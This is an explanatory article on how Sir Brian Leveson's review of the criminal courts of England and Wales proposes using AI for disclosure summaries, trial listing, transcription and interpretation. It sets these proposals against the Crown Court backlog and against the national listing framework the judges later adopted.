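# The Leveson review's proposals for AI in the criminal courts of England and Wales

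## Why is there a backlog, and what was the Review asked to do?

The Independent Review of the Criminal Courts is an inquiry into why criminal cases in England and Wales take so long and what could speed them up. The government commissioned Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, to lead it in December 2024, and he published it in two parts, in July 2025 and February 2026. Part II covers efficiency, and some of its many proposals would use artificial intelligence (AI) to help schedule trials, summarise the material that police have gathered, transcribe hearings and fill in for missing interpreters. The Review does not cover Scotland or Northern Ireland, which have their own courts.

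The Review was a response to the backlog in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes. Nearly 80,000 cases were unfinished there in September 2025, and the courts under most strain were setting trial dates as late as 2030. Leveson called the backlogs "truly appalling" in the overview of his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*.

### How a case gets to trial

Suppose the police arrest a man for burglary. They interview him at the station, where a solicitor can advise him. If they need more time, they release him either on bail or "under investigation", a status that puts no real limit on how long they take. When they think they have enough evidence, they send a file to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides on charges in most serious cases and prosecutes them.

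If the CPS charges him, he goes first to a magistrates' court, as virtually every defendant does. Two or three lay magistrates sit there with a legal adviser, or a professional district judge sits alone. Summary offences, the least serious, stay in the magistrates' court. Indictable-only offences, such as murder and rape, go to the Crown Court. Burglary is usually one of the large group in between, called "either-way" offences. The magistrates can send an either-way case to the Crown Court if they think it is too serious for them. If they decide to keep it, the defendant can still insist on a jury, which is known as the right to elect. Magistrates' courts, which have no juries, handle more than 90% of criminal cases, according to Part I of the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts.

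The alleged burglar's first appearance in the Crown Court is normally a plea and trial preparation hearing, where a judge asks how he pleads. If he pleads guilty, only sentencing remains. If he pleads not guilty, the judge sets a timetable and the court looks for a date, a room and a trial judge. This is called listing, and judges are responsible for it, though court staff do most of it. While he waits, the prosecution has a duty, called disclosure, to review the material the police collected that it does not plan to use, and to give his lawyers anything that might weaken its case or help his. A solicitor prepares the defence and a barrister usually argues it in court. Legal aid pays for most Crown Court defendants.

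Crown Court trials often don't go ahead on the date set. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) counts 7,766 trials in the three months to the end of June 2026, of which 44% went ahead. Another 31% "cracked", meaning the case ended without a trial, typically because the defendant pleaded guilty late or the prosecution dropped the case. The other 25% were ineffective because someone needed for the trial was missing, such as a barrister, a witness or the prisoner, and staff had to find a new date. If the trial goes ahead and the jury convicts the defendant, the judge passes sentence, sometimes after a report from the Probation Service.

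His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) runs the court buildings and employs the staff, but no single body runs the case. In Part I Leveson noted that chief constables answer to local police and crime commissioners, the CPS to the Attorney General, and HMCTS jointly to the Lord Chancellor (the justice secretary) and the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary. Barristers and solicitors answer to none of them. Each body has its own budget and none has to spend it on helping another. This matters because an hour that a police force saves by preparing a thin case file can waste a morning in court at someone else's expense.

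### How long the queue is

The backlog is officially called the open caseload, meaning cases that have entered a court and still have at least one unresolved offence. In the Crown Court it rose slowly from about 32,000 cases in 1990 to about 55,000 in 2014, then fell for four years. The Ministry of Justice's yearly figures start near the end of that decline.

| Year | Crown Court cases received | Cases finished | Open on 31 December |
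|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 112,020 | 120,135 | 43,170 |
| 2017 | 109,397 | 113,039 | 39,082 |
| 2018 | 98,130 | 103,618 | 33,188 |
| 2019 | 102,487 | 97,373 | 38,341 |
| 2020 | 95,549 | 76,572 | 57,378 |
| 2021 | 95,594 | 93,399 | 59,008 |
| 2022 | 94,798 | 90,124 | 63,142 |
| 2023 | 107,417 | 102,149 | 67,599 |
| 2024 | 121,659 | 114,237 | 74,472 |
| 2025 | 120,693 | 114,490 | 80,462 |

(The columns do not quite add up, because the Ministry counts live cases on a given day and does not work the total out from the other two.)

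The table shows that the caseload rose by about 19,000 in 2020, when the pandemic began, which is 45% of the growth between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025. The rest built up in years when courts were completing more and more cases. In 2025 the Crown Court completed about 17,000 more cases than in 2019, but it also received about 18,000 more.

The Ministry of Justice's latest count, published on 24 September 2026, is 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, more than double the figure for the end of 2019. The next count is due on 10 December. In the summer, the Bar Council's *New court stats cast serious doubts over plans to cut jury trials* (2026) reported a dip from 80,098 cases to 80,061 in the first quarter of the year, and the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) called it the first quarterly fall since 2023. Both bodies represent barristers and were fighting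 the government's plans for juries. A fall of 37 cases is too small to mean anything, since the Ministry revises its counts by more than that. It first put the total for the end of 2025 at 80,203, in that quarter's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026), then at 80,098 three months later, and now puts it at 80,462. Growth has slowed, however. In March 2025 the Ministry projected about 105,000 open cases by March 2029, a rise of more than 7,000 a year. Over the next fifteen months, the caseload grew at roughly half that rate.

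Magistrates' courts have far more open cases, 380,230 on the same date, but they clear them much faster. About half are minor matters under the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate usually decides from the documents alone. At the current rate, the magistrates' courts have a little over three months' worth of open cases and the Crown Court has nearly nine.

The nine-month average understates how long Crown Court defendants wait for a trial, because guilty pleas bring it down. For a defendant who wants a trial, the average gap between the plea hearing and the trial date was 495 days in October 2024, on an experimental measure that Leveson's team calculated from HMCTS records. Leveson retold the BBC's account of a boy of 17 whom police accused of a serious violent crime in January 2018. The courts moved his trial six times, the last time to January 2025, by which point he was 24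 and had had a breakdown. Victims wait too, and some withdraw so that they can get on with their lives. The number of people in prison awaiting trial or sentence nearly doubled between the end of 2018 and the end of 2024, from about 8,800 to about 17,000.

### Where the backlog came from

Leveson put lack of money first among the causes of the backlog. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body whose figures he used, found that day-to-day spending by the Ministry of Justice fell by about 30% in real terms between 2007/08 and 2016/17, and that the 2025/26 budget was still 14% below its 2007/08 level. Investment in buildings fell by around 70%, and the court estate now needs £1.3 billion of repairs. HMCTS lost a fifth of its staff between 2010/11 and 2023/24. Spending on criminal legal aid dropped by about 40% between 2005/06 and 2016/17, partly because there were fewer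 cases and partly because ministers cut the fees. Many lawyers responded by leaving criminal work for better-paid jobs. Without barristers, courts cannot use the judges and courtrooms they have, and training new criminal lawyers takes years.

The backlog fell by 22,000 cases between 2014 and 2018, even though these were some of the tightest years for funding. Leveson's explanation is that perhaps fewer cases reached the courts because the police and the CPS were also short of money, and that the government then cut court funding to match. His explanation fits the figures. After 2019 ministers recruited police officers again and prosecutions rose, but the staff, lawyers and usable courtrooms had gone. On this account, the cuts did their damage later, because they had removed the spare capacity the system needed when cases increased again.

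Cases have also become slower to try. A jury trial for an indictable-only offence took about 11 hours of court time in 2001 and more than 22 in 2024. Much of the extra time goes on safeguards few people would want to give up: rules on how police treat suspects, disclosure to the defence, and "special measures" such as pre-recorded evidence for vulnerable witnesses. The rest comes from the growth of evidence. An ordinary investigation can now turn up the contents of several phones, plus location records and video, and somebody has to go through it all before a small part of it reaches a jury. The mix of cases has also shifted towards violence and sexual offences, which are harder to try quickly.

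Two shocks then hit this system. In 2020 the pandemic cut the number of Crown Court trials from 24,276 to 10,593. In 2022 criminal barristers refused work in a dispute over legal aid fees, and 36% of that year's trials were ineffective, compared with 16% in 2019. The rate has since fallen, but only to 25%. With about 30,000 trials a year, staff must list about 7,500 of them again.

Late guilty pleas, the last cause on Leveson's list, are also an effect of the backlog. A defendant who pleads guilty at the first opportunity gets a third off his sentence, while one who waits until the first day of trial gets a tenth. But when the trial is years away, a guilty defendant on bail may delay his plea to stay free for longer, and he may hope that the witnesses will give up. Among defendants who pleaded guilty to all charges, the share who did so only at their fourth hearing or later rose from 12%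 in 2019 to 22% in 2024. The overall share of defendants who plead guilty changed little over a longer period (64% in 2016, 61% in 2024), so the rise seems mostly to reflect the same pleas arriving later, although the more serious mix of cases probably accounts for some of it. Each late plea takes up hearings and preparation that other cases needed, which lengthens the queue and gives defendants more reason to wait.

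Leveson did not try to calculate how much each cause contributed, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the causes worsen each other. AI can plausibly help with a few of them (the reading of digital evidence, the relisting of trials), but it can do nothing about leaking roofs or barristers moving to commercial law.

### Leveson and his instructions

Leveson became a barrister in 1970 and went on to be President of the Queen's Bench Division and Head of Criminal Justice, two of the most senior judicial posts in the country, before he retired as a judge in 2019. Most people in Britain know him for the public inquiry into the press that followed the phone-hacking scandal and reported in 2012. He had also already looked for ways to streamline criminal cases as public funding fell, in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Review of Efficiency in Criminal Proceedings* (2015), but was instructed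 to do so without changing legislation.

Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, announced the new Review on 12 December 2024, when the backlog stood at 73,000 cases. PublicTechnology reported at the time that the government expected the backlog to keep growing even if the Crown Court sat at full capacity. The terms of reference, in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, required Leveson to find ways of keeping more cases in the lower courts. They also required him to examine how efficiently cases move from charge to verdict, including what new technologies, "including Artificial Intelligence", could do for the courts. He had to take account of what the government could realistically afford and respect the separation between ministers and an independent judiciary, which matters for any proposal affecting listing. Two of his five expert advisers came from technology: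 Jay Bangle, a former chief technology officer at HMCTS, and Katie Atkinson, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool who has worked on AI and law for over twenty years.

According to the same document, courts and other agencies had put most of the 2015 recommendations into effect by 2016, but the caseload has since almost doubled. This ought to temper hopes for efficiency drives. The recommendations plainly did not prevent the crisis, but they may still have helped. The pandemic came in between, and nobody knows how long the queue would be without them.

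### Two parts, 180 recommendations

Part I, published on 9 July 2025, deals with the structure of the courts and makes 45 recommendations. The controversial ones would mean fewer jury trials. Leveson proposed ending the right to elect a jury trial for offences with a maximum sentence of two years or less, and reclassifying a list of either-way offences as summary offences. He also proposed a Bench Division of the Crown Court, in which a judge and two magistrates would try either-way cases likely to result in three years' custody or less, without a jury. A judge sitting alone would try serious and complex frauds, and judges could order trial by judge alone in other exceptionally long or complicated cases. Any other Crown Court defendant could ask to be tried by a judge alone.

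Leveson's team estimated that the changes to the right to elect, the reclassified offences and the Bench Division would together save about 9,000 Crown Court sitting days a year. A sitting day is one judge in one courtroom for one day. The allocation at the time was a record 110,000 days, and Leveson wanted it to rise to 130,000 once there were enough judges, lawyers and staff. Ministers at first went further than he had on juries, then scrapped the plan to curb jury trials in October 2026 (Lithgow, 2026, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*).

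Part II followed on 4 February 2026. It makes 135 recommendations, as a minister told the UK Parliament (2026) that day, on subjects ranging from police case files to bus lanes for prison vans. The two parts together make 180 recommendations, a figure some accounts mistakenly give for Part II alone. Part II mentions AI in many places, always as one tool among other measures.

Leveson insisted that the two parts belong together. He wrote that neither more money nor efficiency would be enough alone, and that recovery needs "money, structural reform and efficiency" at once. Some modelling supported his claim that extra funding alone would fail. His claim about the whole package rests more on judgement, because he had time to model only a few of the Part I proposals and could not model how they would interact. He said he could not guarantee success. If he is right that all three are necessary,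 the loss of the jury proposals removes much of the structural reform, and funding and efficiency measures, including AI, must contribute more.

### What "AI" means here

The Review uses "AI" for several different technologies. Speech recognition turns sound into text. Engineers train it on many hours of recorded speech with matching transcripts, and it then produces the most likely words for a new recording. Strong accents, bad microphones and people talking over each other make it less accurate. Machine translation learns in a similar way from texts that exist in two languages. Software for live interpreting often combines the two by transcribing a sentence, translating it and reading the result aloud, so transcription errors carry through to the translation. Prediction from case data is older and closer to ordinary statistics. Developers fit a model to thousands of finished cases, using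 what the court knew beforehand (the charge, the number of defendants, the number of witnesses) and what then happened. For a new case, the model might estimate that the trial will last four days or that it has a one-in-three chance of cracking.

Developers train large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. The models can summarise a document, answer questions about it, translate it or draft a reply, which makes them by far the most flexible of these tools. They also produce false statements, known as hallucinations, that read as smoothly as true ones. The notorious legal example is a citation of a case that never existed. The categories overlap more than they used to, since language models now translate well and some take in speech directly. But a court can check a transcript against the recording, and a predicted trial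 length against the real one, more easily than it can check a summary of ten thousand phone messages, because the only sure way to find out what the summary missed is to read the messages.

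## What did the Review recommend on AI, and where did it draw the line?

Leveson recommended AI for seven kinds of work, from the decision to charge a suspect to an appeal against conviction. The tools would summarise, transcribe, translate or make suggestions, but people would make the decisions, including whether a defendant is guilty and what sentence he gets.

Part II of the review is 728 pages long, according to the Magistrates' Association in *We welcome recommendations in Part 2 of the Leveson Review* (2026), and the AI proposals are scattered through it. Leveson summarises the main ones in *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts Overview*, though he warns that the summary is no substitute for the full text. The table lists the uses he names there, along with summaries of the initial prosecution case, a use reported by the Law Gazette. In the overview, he does not always say who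 would be responsible for a tool, so the third column shows who is responsible for the task today.

| Task for AI | Place in the Review | Who is responsible for the task | What Leveson wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tools for charging decisions | Part II, chapter 4 | Police and CPS | Build the tools |
| Summaries of the initial details of the prosecution case | Part II | Police and CPS | Use AI more |
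| Summaries for disclosure schedules | Part II, chapter 5 (recommendations 81–90) | Police and CPS | Use AI |
| Listing | Part II, chapter 6 (recommendation 92 lays the groundwork) | Judges, with HMCTS staff | Agree national rules, with AI tools to help apply them |
| Transcription | Part I, on appeals from magistrates' courts, and Part II | HMCTS | Record magistrates' hearings, then transcribe the parts an appeal needs |
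| Interpretation | Part II, chapter 9 (recommendations in the 130s) | HMCTS, through contractors | Pilot, then deploy within limits |
| Improving staff skills | Part II, chapter 10 | All the agencies | Use AI |

Suppose again that the police have arrested a man for burglary. A support tool could help the police and the CPS decide more quickly whether to charge him, though the decision would stay theirs. The police must also produce a schedule, which lists the relevant material they don't plan to use as evidence. The Home Office explains in *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) that each item needs a description good enough for a prosecutor to review it properly. Leveson wants AI to produce summaries for the schedules, and he would let the defence propose search terms for the material itself. The prosecution must give the man the initial details of its case early on, and AI could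 summarise those too. Later it could help the court find a trial date. If he needs an interpreter at a preliminary hearing and none is available, software could interpret for him.

AI transcription could support a change in the law on appeals from magistrates' courts, as well as saving time. When Leveson wrote, a defendant convicted by magistrates could have his case heard again in the Crown Court without asking permission. Leveson would make him ask for permission to appeal, and only on a point of law. A judge can hardly consider such a request without knowing what happened in the lower court, so Leveson also wants magistrates' courts to make audio recordings, from which AI could transcribe the relevant parts.

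In the overview, Leveson asks for a pilot only for interpretation. For the other uses, he recommends that the agencies build or use the tools. Ministers have been more cautious about transcripts. In April 2026 they commissioned research into whether AI can produce them faster and more cheaply, according to the New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026).

Leveson recommended abolishing some of the heaviest paperwork instead of automating it. The police have to black out personal details before they send material to the CPS for a charging decision. Software can do some of this, but Leveson would drop the requirement. He would also abolish the "rebuttable presumption", under which prosecutors initially assume that certain kinds of material should go to the defence. He thinks it leads them to hand over a lot that neither weakens their case nor helps the defendant. Abolishing a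 task saves more time than automating it and introduces no software errors, but it may also remove a protection that the task gave someone.

The table leaves out several proposals that sound like AI but may not be. Leveson recommends "technology" to help prepare pre-sentence reports, in which probation staff assess an offender before the judge passes sentence. He doesn't call this AI, although he mentions it in the same sentence as transcription and translation. The work under way looks like ordinary software. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) describes a new digital template and a tool for allocating reports, and lists neither under its heading for AI. Leveson also wants automatic notices telling solicitors about charging decisions, and automation to manage court inboxes. The inbox automation could sort emails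 with either a language model or a few simple rules.

### Human judgement

Szaniszlo, in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*, summed up the limit on AI as "not replace human judgement". Leveson's own wording in the overview is milder. He wants "AI tools to assist this judicial function" (listing), and one of his principles for Part II is "augmenting processes through technology". Both of his phrases imply that people already do the work and will continue to do it.

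By July 2026 the criminal justice agencies had taken a firmer line, agreeing that AI must "assist – not replace" human decision-making and that it needs strong guardrails, transparency, and strict rules on confidentiality and data, the Judiciary of England and Wales reports. The agencies meet in the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, which the Senior Presiding Judge chairs and whose meetings Leveson attended during his Review. So far these principles mostly lack detail. The Judiciary gives no figure for how accurate a tool must be, and doesn't say who is responsible for its mistakes. In the plain-language edition of Part II, the *Independent Review Criminal Courts Part 2 Easy Read*, the Review team likewise wrote that AI "is new and we need to be careful", and that people in the courts had written rules for using it fairly and safely.

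On disclosure, Leveson could build on more detailed work by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, who had reviewed the subject for the government and reported in March 2025. According to the Home Office's summary, Fisher wanted AI tools to keep auditable records and to stay "always under human control". He also proposed a working group of investigators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges to consider how to measure the tools' accuracy, security and value for money, what training their users need, and how far everyone could trust them. That list could be a starting point for turning "assist, not replace" into a set of tests.

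The principle gives more protection in some tasks than in others. A judge can see whether a suggested trial date makes sense because the reasons for and against it are in front of her. A prosecutor who relies on an AI summary of a long message thread can't see what it left out. Leveson's proposal to let the defence suggest search terms gives the other side a way to find material without relying on the summary, but only if the defence can guess what to search for.

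Interpretation fits the principle worst, because the software would do a person's whole job. The judge would still make every decision, but perhaps nobody in the room could check the words she relied on. Leveson had reason to worry about accuracy, because his sources scored AI translation at 80% for Spanish and as low as 6% for some languages (Yates, 2026, *Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II*). So he limited AI interpretation by type of hearing. After a pilot, and if the interpreters' contracts allow it, courts could use AI where no interpreter is available and at preliminary hearings, "but not trial or sentencing".

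That sentence leaves two points unclear. The first is whether the ban on using AI at trials still applies when no interpreter can be found, though it would make little sense if it didn't. The second is whether AI could interpret at the plea and trial preparation hearing. This counts as a preliminary hearing, but a defendant can plead guilty there and lose his chance of a trial, so a mistranslation could do as much harm as one in front of a jury. Leveson proposed that most preliminary hearings should take place partly by video, but he made an exception for this one (recommendation 119, which the Judiciary of England and Wales reproduces). He mentions no such exception for AI interpretation in the overview. He may have left it out only for brevity, since his summary of the video proposals omits the exception too, but a court running a pilot would need to know whether it could use AI at this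 hearing.

### What Leveson left to people

Leveson does not propose anywhere in the overview that AI should decide on charges, bail, guilt or sentence, or predict who will reoffend. His alternatives to a jury are all human, and he argues for trial by judge alone partly because the defendant gets a reasoned judgment, which a jury doesn't give. If software did influence sentencing under his proposals, it would probably be through pre-sentence reports, which judges use when choosing between prison and a community sentence. The term "technology" could cover a clerical tool that fills in an offender's address or one that drafts the assessment of his risk, which would influence the sentence.

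He also says little in the overview about how AI can go wrong. Its passages on AI do not mention bias, or who would be accountable for an error. PROBabLE Futures' *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Levesons Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025), from a research project at Northumbria University, had warned him that inaccurate output from an AI tool can have serious knock-on effects elsewhere in the criminal justice system. This is a particular risk when each agency builds on the work of the one before. A mistake in a police summary could pass into the charging decision, the prosecutor's case and then the judge's notes, and would look better supported each time someone relied on it.

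The same researchers were worried about evidence that AI tools help to produce, such as (hypothetically) a voice that software has picked out of a noisy recording. They wanted urgent work on its reliability, including mock trials to see how courts would handle it, before it becomes common in trials. They also thought that new rules of evidence might be necessary. This is a different problem from the courts' own use of AI, and an efficiency review was perhaps not the place to solve it. The closest recommendation among those the judges answered is number 136, which concerns judges' training in expert scientific evidence but doesn't mention AI.

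### What has to come first

Most of the tools would need data that the agencies can't easily share. The police, the CPS, the courts and the prisons use separate computer systems, many of them old, and staff often retype information from one into another. To recommend a realistic trial date, for example, a listing tool might need data on whether the defendant is in prison, whether the prosecution is ready and which judges are free. Leveson recommends better data and systems that can exchange it, for instance through application programming interfaces, which are standard ways for one program to request information from another. He wants the scheduling tools and live dashboards built into Common Platform, the courts' digital case system.

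Leveson found no consistency in how courts across the country list their cases, so software that learned from past practice would pick up a mixture of local habits. In recommendation 92 he asked the senior judges to write a national listing framework for the Crown Court. It had to contain common terms, common principles and a definitive list of the factors that give a case priority, with an "objective weighting" for each, all in a form that developers could readily turn into a digital tool. He addressed the recommendation to judges because listing is their responsibility, although a minister told the UK Parliament in February 2026 that ministers have a duty to support it.

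Much of the human judgement would go into setting those weights. Somebody has to decide how far a frightened witness should move a case up the queue compared with a defendant who has spent a year in prison awaiting trial. Listing officers and judges already make such choices case by case, without having to put a number on them. A published set of weights would be easier to challenge than the habits of a local court, but any mistake in it would affect every court at once. Leveson took a similar approach to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which set out what each side must do and when. He wants them simplified and digitised so that the agencies can build them into their software.

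Leveson's plan for appeals depends on audio recording in magistrates' courts, because AI can't transcribe a hearing that nobody recorded. He regards investment in courtroom technology as critical, since courts need working screens and speakers even to show CCTV or footage from police body cameras. Yates, who has written a book on "over-efficiency" in the lower criminal courts, centres his criticism on the state of this equipment. Leveson admits in Part II that courtrooms have poor acoustics and unreliable microphones and speakers, and Yates asks why anyone should expect courts to manage a complicated new technology when they have failed to look after simple ones. That is a good question about speech recognition and live interpreting, which need clear sound, but it has much less force for disclosure summaries, which don't use courtroom microphones.

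All of this costs money before it saves any, and Leveson did not rank his recommendations by priority. The order matters a great deal for AI, because a department that bought an interpreting system before it fixed the microphones would probably get poor results and might wrongly blame the AI. Leveson did propose a "Prime Minister's Criminal Justice Adviser" with legal authority to coordinate the separate agencies. He also wanted the adviser to take charge of evaluating the reforms from the start.

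### How much of Part II is about AI?

Katie Atkinson, an AI specialist and the computer scientist among Sir Brian Leveson's five advisers, contributed her expertise to Part II of the Review, according to the University of Liverpool's *Sir Brian Leveson to speak on government criminal courts review*. The recommendations are Leveson's own, and he writes them in the first person.

Szaniszlo's headline said Leveson had told the courts to use AI to help tackle the backlog, and the Law Gazette wrote that AI "features significantly" in his recommendations. Both descriptions are fair, but alone they would probably lead a reader to overestimate AI's share of his proposals. AI comes up in six of the first 43 numbered paragraphs of the overview, usually in a single sentence among several other proposals. If each of the seven uses in the table took up two recommendations, they would make up about a tenth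 of the 135.

The judges' response gives another rough measure. It quotes 28 of Part II's recommendations, about a fifth of them, and none mentions AI. The closest is recommendation 92, which refers to a "digital listing tool". The 28 concern judges, so they leave out most of the police and CPS work, where Leveson had more ambitious plans for AI. Still, they are fairly typical of much of Part II, which recommends better forms, training for magistrates, video links for police witnesses and notice periods for judges who retire. Ministers have since accepted most of the Review's 180 recommendations, at least in principle. When they announced this in October, the technology they promoted was a £17.4 million trial of video hearings from police cells. The Ministry of Justice's press release, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), does not mention AI.

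Leveson hoped for more from AI, however, than a count of his recommendations suggests. In some of the full report's bolder passages, collected by Yates, he wrote that the courts' environment "may be unrecognisable" within a decade, that he endorsed the "widespread adoption" of AI tools because of the time they could save, and that AI translation might soon overtake human interpreters. Yates calls this vision "borderline utopian" and the safeguards "somewhat performative". The prediction about interpreters seems at odds with a score of 6%, but Leveson recommended only a pilot that excluded trials and sentencing, which is hardly reckless. The charge of optimism fits better where he asked for tools without asking for them to be tested first, as he did in the overview for charging decisions and disclosure.

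Those are also the areas where he thinks the need is greatest. Three weeks after he published Part II, he warned that prosecutors face "disaster" if they cannot learn to use AI to review digital material, according to Law360's *Leveson Warns Justice System Faces Disaster Without AI* (2026). He argues that because of the volume of material, investigators and prosecutors will struggle to bring the largest cases to trial without new tools. In the overview, he does not make as strong a claim for AI in listing, transcription or interpreting.

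## Can AI schedule trials better?

AI could probably help courts waste less time by predicting which trials will be ready on the day and how long they will last. Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts began testing such a tool in early 2026, but ministers have announced no results. But data can't settle whose case should go first, and judges have kept that decision for themselves.

### Why courts book too many trials

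At each Crown Court centre, a Resident Judge is responsible for listing and HMCTS listing officers do the daily work. To start a trial, they need a judge, a courtroom, court staff, a jury, barristers for both sides, the witnesses and the defendant, all at the same time. Murders and serious sexual offences need a judge with special authorisation. The defendant may be coming by van from a distant prison. If one of these people doesn't arrive, the others have often wasted their day.

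Much of what listing officers need to know is not in any database. The Criminal Bar Association's *Consultation Criminal Courts Listing CBA Response* (2026) gives the example of barristers' clerks, who know which colleague could replace a barrister who drops out and whether the solicitor would accept the replacement.

Courts also developed their own listing habits to suit their buildings, judges and workloads. Even basic terms came to mean different things in different places, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026). A "floater", for instance, is usually a trial that has a date but no assigned courtroom, and is heard in whichever one comes free. Sometimes courts managed similar cases differently only because of local custom. The Ministry of Justice said many people saw this as a "postcode lottery" for victims.

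The courts all over-list, which means they book more trials than they have room for. They do it because so many trials fall through. Only 44% of Crown Court trials went ahead in the three months to June 2026, so a court that booked one trial per room would often have had a judge with nothing to try. But when more trials are ready than the court expected, some people who have prepared for a trial, perhaps after waiting two years for it, go home without one.

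That also counts as an ineffective trial, so over-listing produces some of the failures it is meant to make up for. About 1,900 trials were ineffective in those three months. Besides over-listing, Leveson blames difficulty getting prisoners to court and shortages of court staff and advocates. In the 1990s, the National Audit Office's *Administration of the Crown Court* had already found that many trials did not take place as listed, and that late changes of plea accounted for about half of those. Cracked trials made up 55% of the trials that did not go ahead as listed in spring 2026.

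### What a prediction is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A court lists two trials for one room. Each has a 0.6 chance of being ready, meaning that everyone is present and the case still needs a trial. The chance that neither is ready is 0.4 × 0.4, so the room stands idle 16% of the time. The chance that both are ready is 0.6 × 0.6, so the court turns a ready trial away 36% of the time.

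Now suppose that half of the trials have a 0.9 chance of being ready and the other half 0.3, so the average is still 0.6, and that a tool can identify which is which. If the court pairs one of each, the room is idle only 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7) and a ready trial is sent away 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). This wastes less time for both the court and everyone else involved.

A starting figure of 0.6 is realistic. The 44% of trials that went ahead were certainly ready. Some of the 25% that were ineffective were also ready, but the court had no room for them, so the true figure is between 44% and 69%.

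The court gains more if the tool can better separate trials that are likely to be ready from those that are not. Suppose the average chance that a trial is ready is *m*, and the tool pairs a trial at *m + d* with one at *m − d*. The chance of an idle room is then (1 − *m*)² − *d*², and the chance of turning a ready trial away is *m*² − *d*². Both are *d*² lower than if the two trials had the same chance *m*. With trials at 0.9 and 0.3, *d* is 0.3 and each risk falls by nine percentage points. With trials at 0.7 and 0.5, each falls by one point, which a court would hardly notice.

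| What the court lists (illustrative) | Idle rooms per 100 | Ready trials without a room, per 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| One trial per room, at 0.6 | 40 | 0 |
| Two trials per room, both at 0.6 | 16 | 36 |
| Two trials per room, at 0.7 and 0.5 | 15 | 35 |
| Two trials per room, at 0.9 and 0.3 | 7 | 27 |
| Four trials sharing two rooms, all at 0.6 | 10 | 30 |
| Four trials sharing two rooms, two at 0.9 and two at 0.3 | 5 | 25 |

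In the last two rows, trials can move between rooms. Sharing two rooms cuts idle time from 16% to 10% without AI, and reduces the tool's gain from nine percentage points to five. Courts already let some trials move in this way.

The gain would probably be smaller still, because listing officers don't pair trials at random. An experienced officer has a fair idea which cases will collapse, so the tool has to predict better than she does. The example also assumes that trials fail independently. If both defendants are in the same late van, careful pairing doesn't help. An idle courtroom is not a complete waste, however, since the judge can use the time for other work.

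Courts also need to predict how long a trial will last, because one that overruns by two days delays whatever was planned for those days, and one that finishes early leaves a gap in the schedule. They now rely mainly on the lawyers' estimates. An AI tool could compare an estimate with how long similar trials took, and if the estimate was much shorter, the judge could ask the lawyers why.

In every row with two trials per room, 120 of the 200 trials are ready. The tool finds rooms for more of them, but it doesn't make any trial more likely to be ready. People could do that if the warning came early enough. Suppose the tool gives a trial a 0.3 chance of being ready because an expert's report is missing, and someone then gets the report. If staff could raise most trials to 0.9 like this, the court could list one per room, leave ten rooms in a hundred idle and turn nobody away. I expect predictions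 to help more when used this way than when used to pair trials.

The courts are already adding people to do this sort of chasing. Leveson recommended that all courts adopt the final review hearings that Liverpool Crown Court had piloted, subject to evaluation. In their reply, the judges said staff must now meet prosecutors and the unit that looks after witnesses in the third week before each trial week, to check which trials are likely to go ahead. In October, the Ministry of Justice also announced spending of up to £5 million on case coordinators for every Crown Court.

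### Whose case goes first?

Anyone can check a prediction against what happened. If a tool gives each of a hundred trials a 30% chance of being ready, about thirty of them should be ready. Deciding which trials take priority requires a judgement about whose delay matters more, which can't be checked in that way.

Suppose (with invented numbers again) that a court gives a case ten points for a vulnerable witness, six for a defendant in custody and one for every month of waiting. A drugs case whose defendant has waited eight months in custody scores 14. An assault case with a vulnerable witness, a defendant on bail and a wait of three months scores 13, so the drugs case goes first. If custody is worth four points instead of six, the assault case goes first. No set of past cases could show which number is right. A model could learn which number best matches judges' past decisions, but those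 decisions may have been wrong, and they varied from court to court.

Leveson asked for weights like these in recommendation 92, as part of the national framework for listing. He called them "objective", although somebody has to choose them.

The judges published their National Listing Framework on 6 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Its central principle, set out in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), is that a case's priority depends on the "human impact of delay", meaning how delay affects the people involved and the fairness of the proceedings. Judges must consider six primary factors, including the seriousness of the offence, whether the defendant is in custody, and whether delay will damage the evidence. The efficient use of courtrooms is only a secondary factor. The framework contains no numerical weights. The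 judge puts the case into a tier at the plea hearing.

| Tier | Which cases | Usual kind of trial date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any case involving a death, or a highly vulnerable victim, witness or defendant | Fixed |
| 2 | Cases that delay is likely to harm, including most sexual offences, and trials of more than five days | Fixed |
| 3 | Other cases that need evidence from ordinary witnesses | Flexible |
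| 4 | Cases that rest mainly on police or documentary evidence | Flexible |

Tiers 5 to 7 cover High Court judges' cases, terrorism and economic crime, and these cases usually get fixed dates too. A fixed date means the court is highly confident of having a judge and a courtroom that day. With a flexible date, the trial should start within a window of a week at most.

The case of the alleged burglar from earlier could fall into Tier 2, 3 or 4, depending on the evidence. It probably belongs in Tier 2 if it relies on what a frightened householder remembers. It may belong in Tier 3 if the householder is only confirming what was stolen, or in Tier 4 if the evidence comes mostly from CCTV and police officers. Being in custody would count in his favour but wouldn't decide the tier. The court would still have to try to meet his custody time limit, the legal limit on how long he can be held before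 trial.

Leveson therefore got some of what he asked for. Courts now have common terms, common principles and a scheme of priorities, and they may no longer use "floater" or "backer". They don't have his definitive list of factors, because the last primary factor is "any other circumstance" that makes delay worse. The factors also have no weights. The judges did not explain this in their formal reply to him, but they wrote in their introduction to the framework that it does not reduce their decisions to an "automated process".

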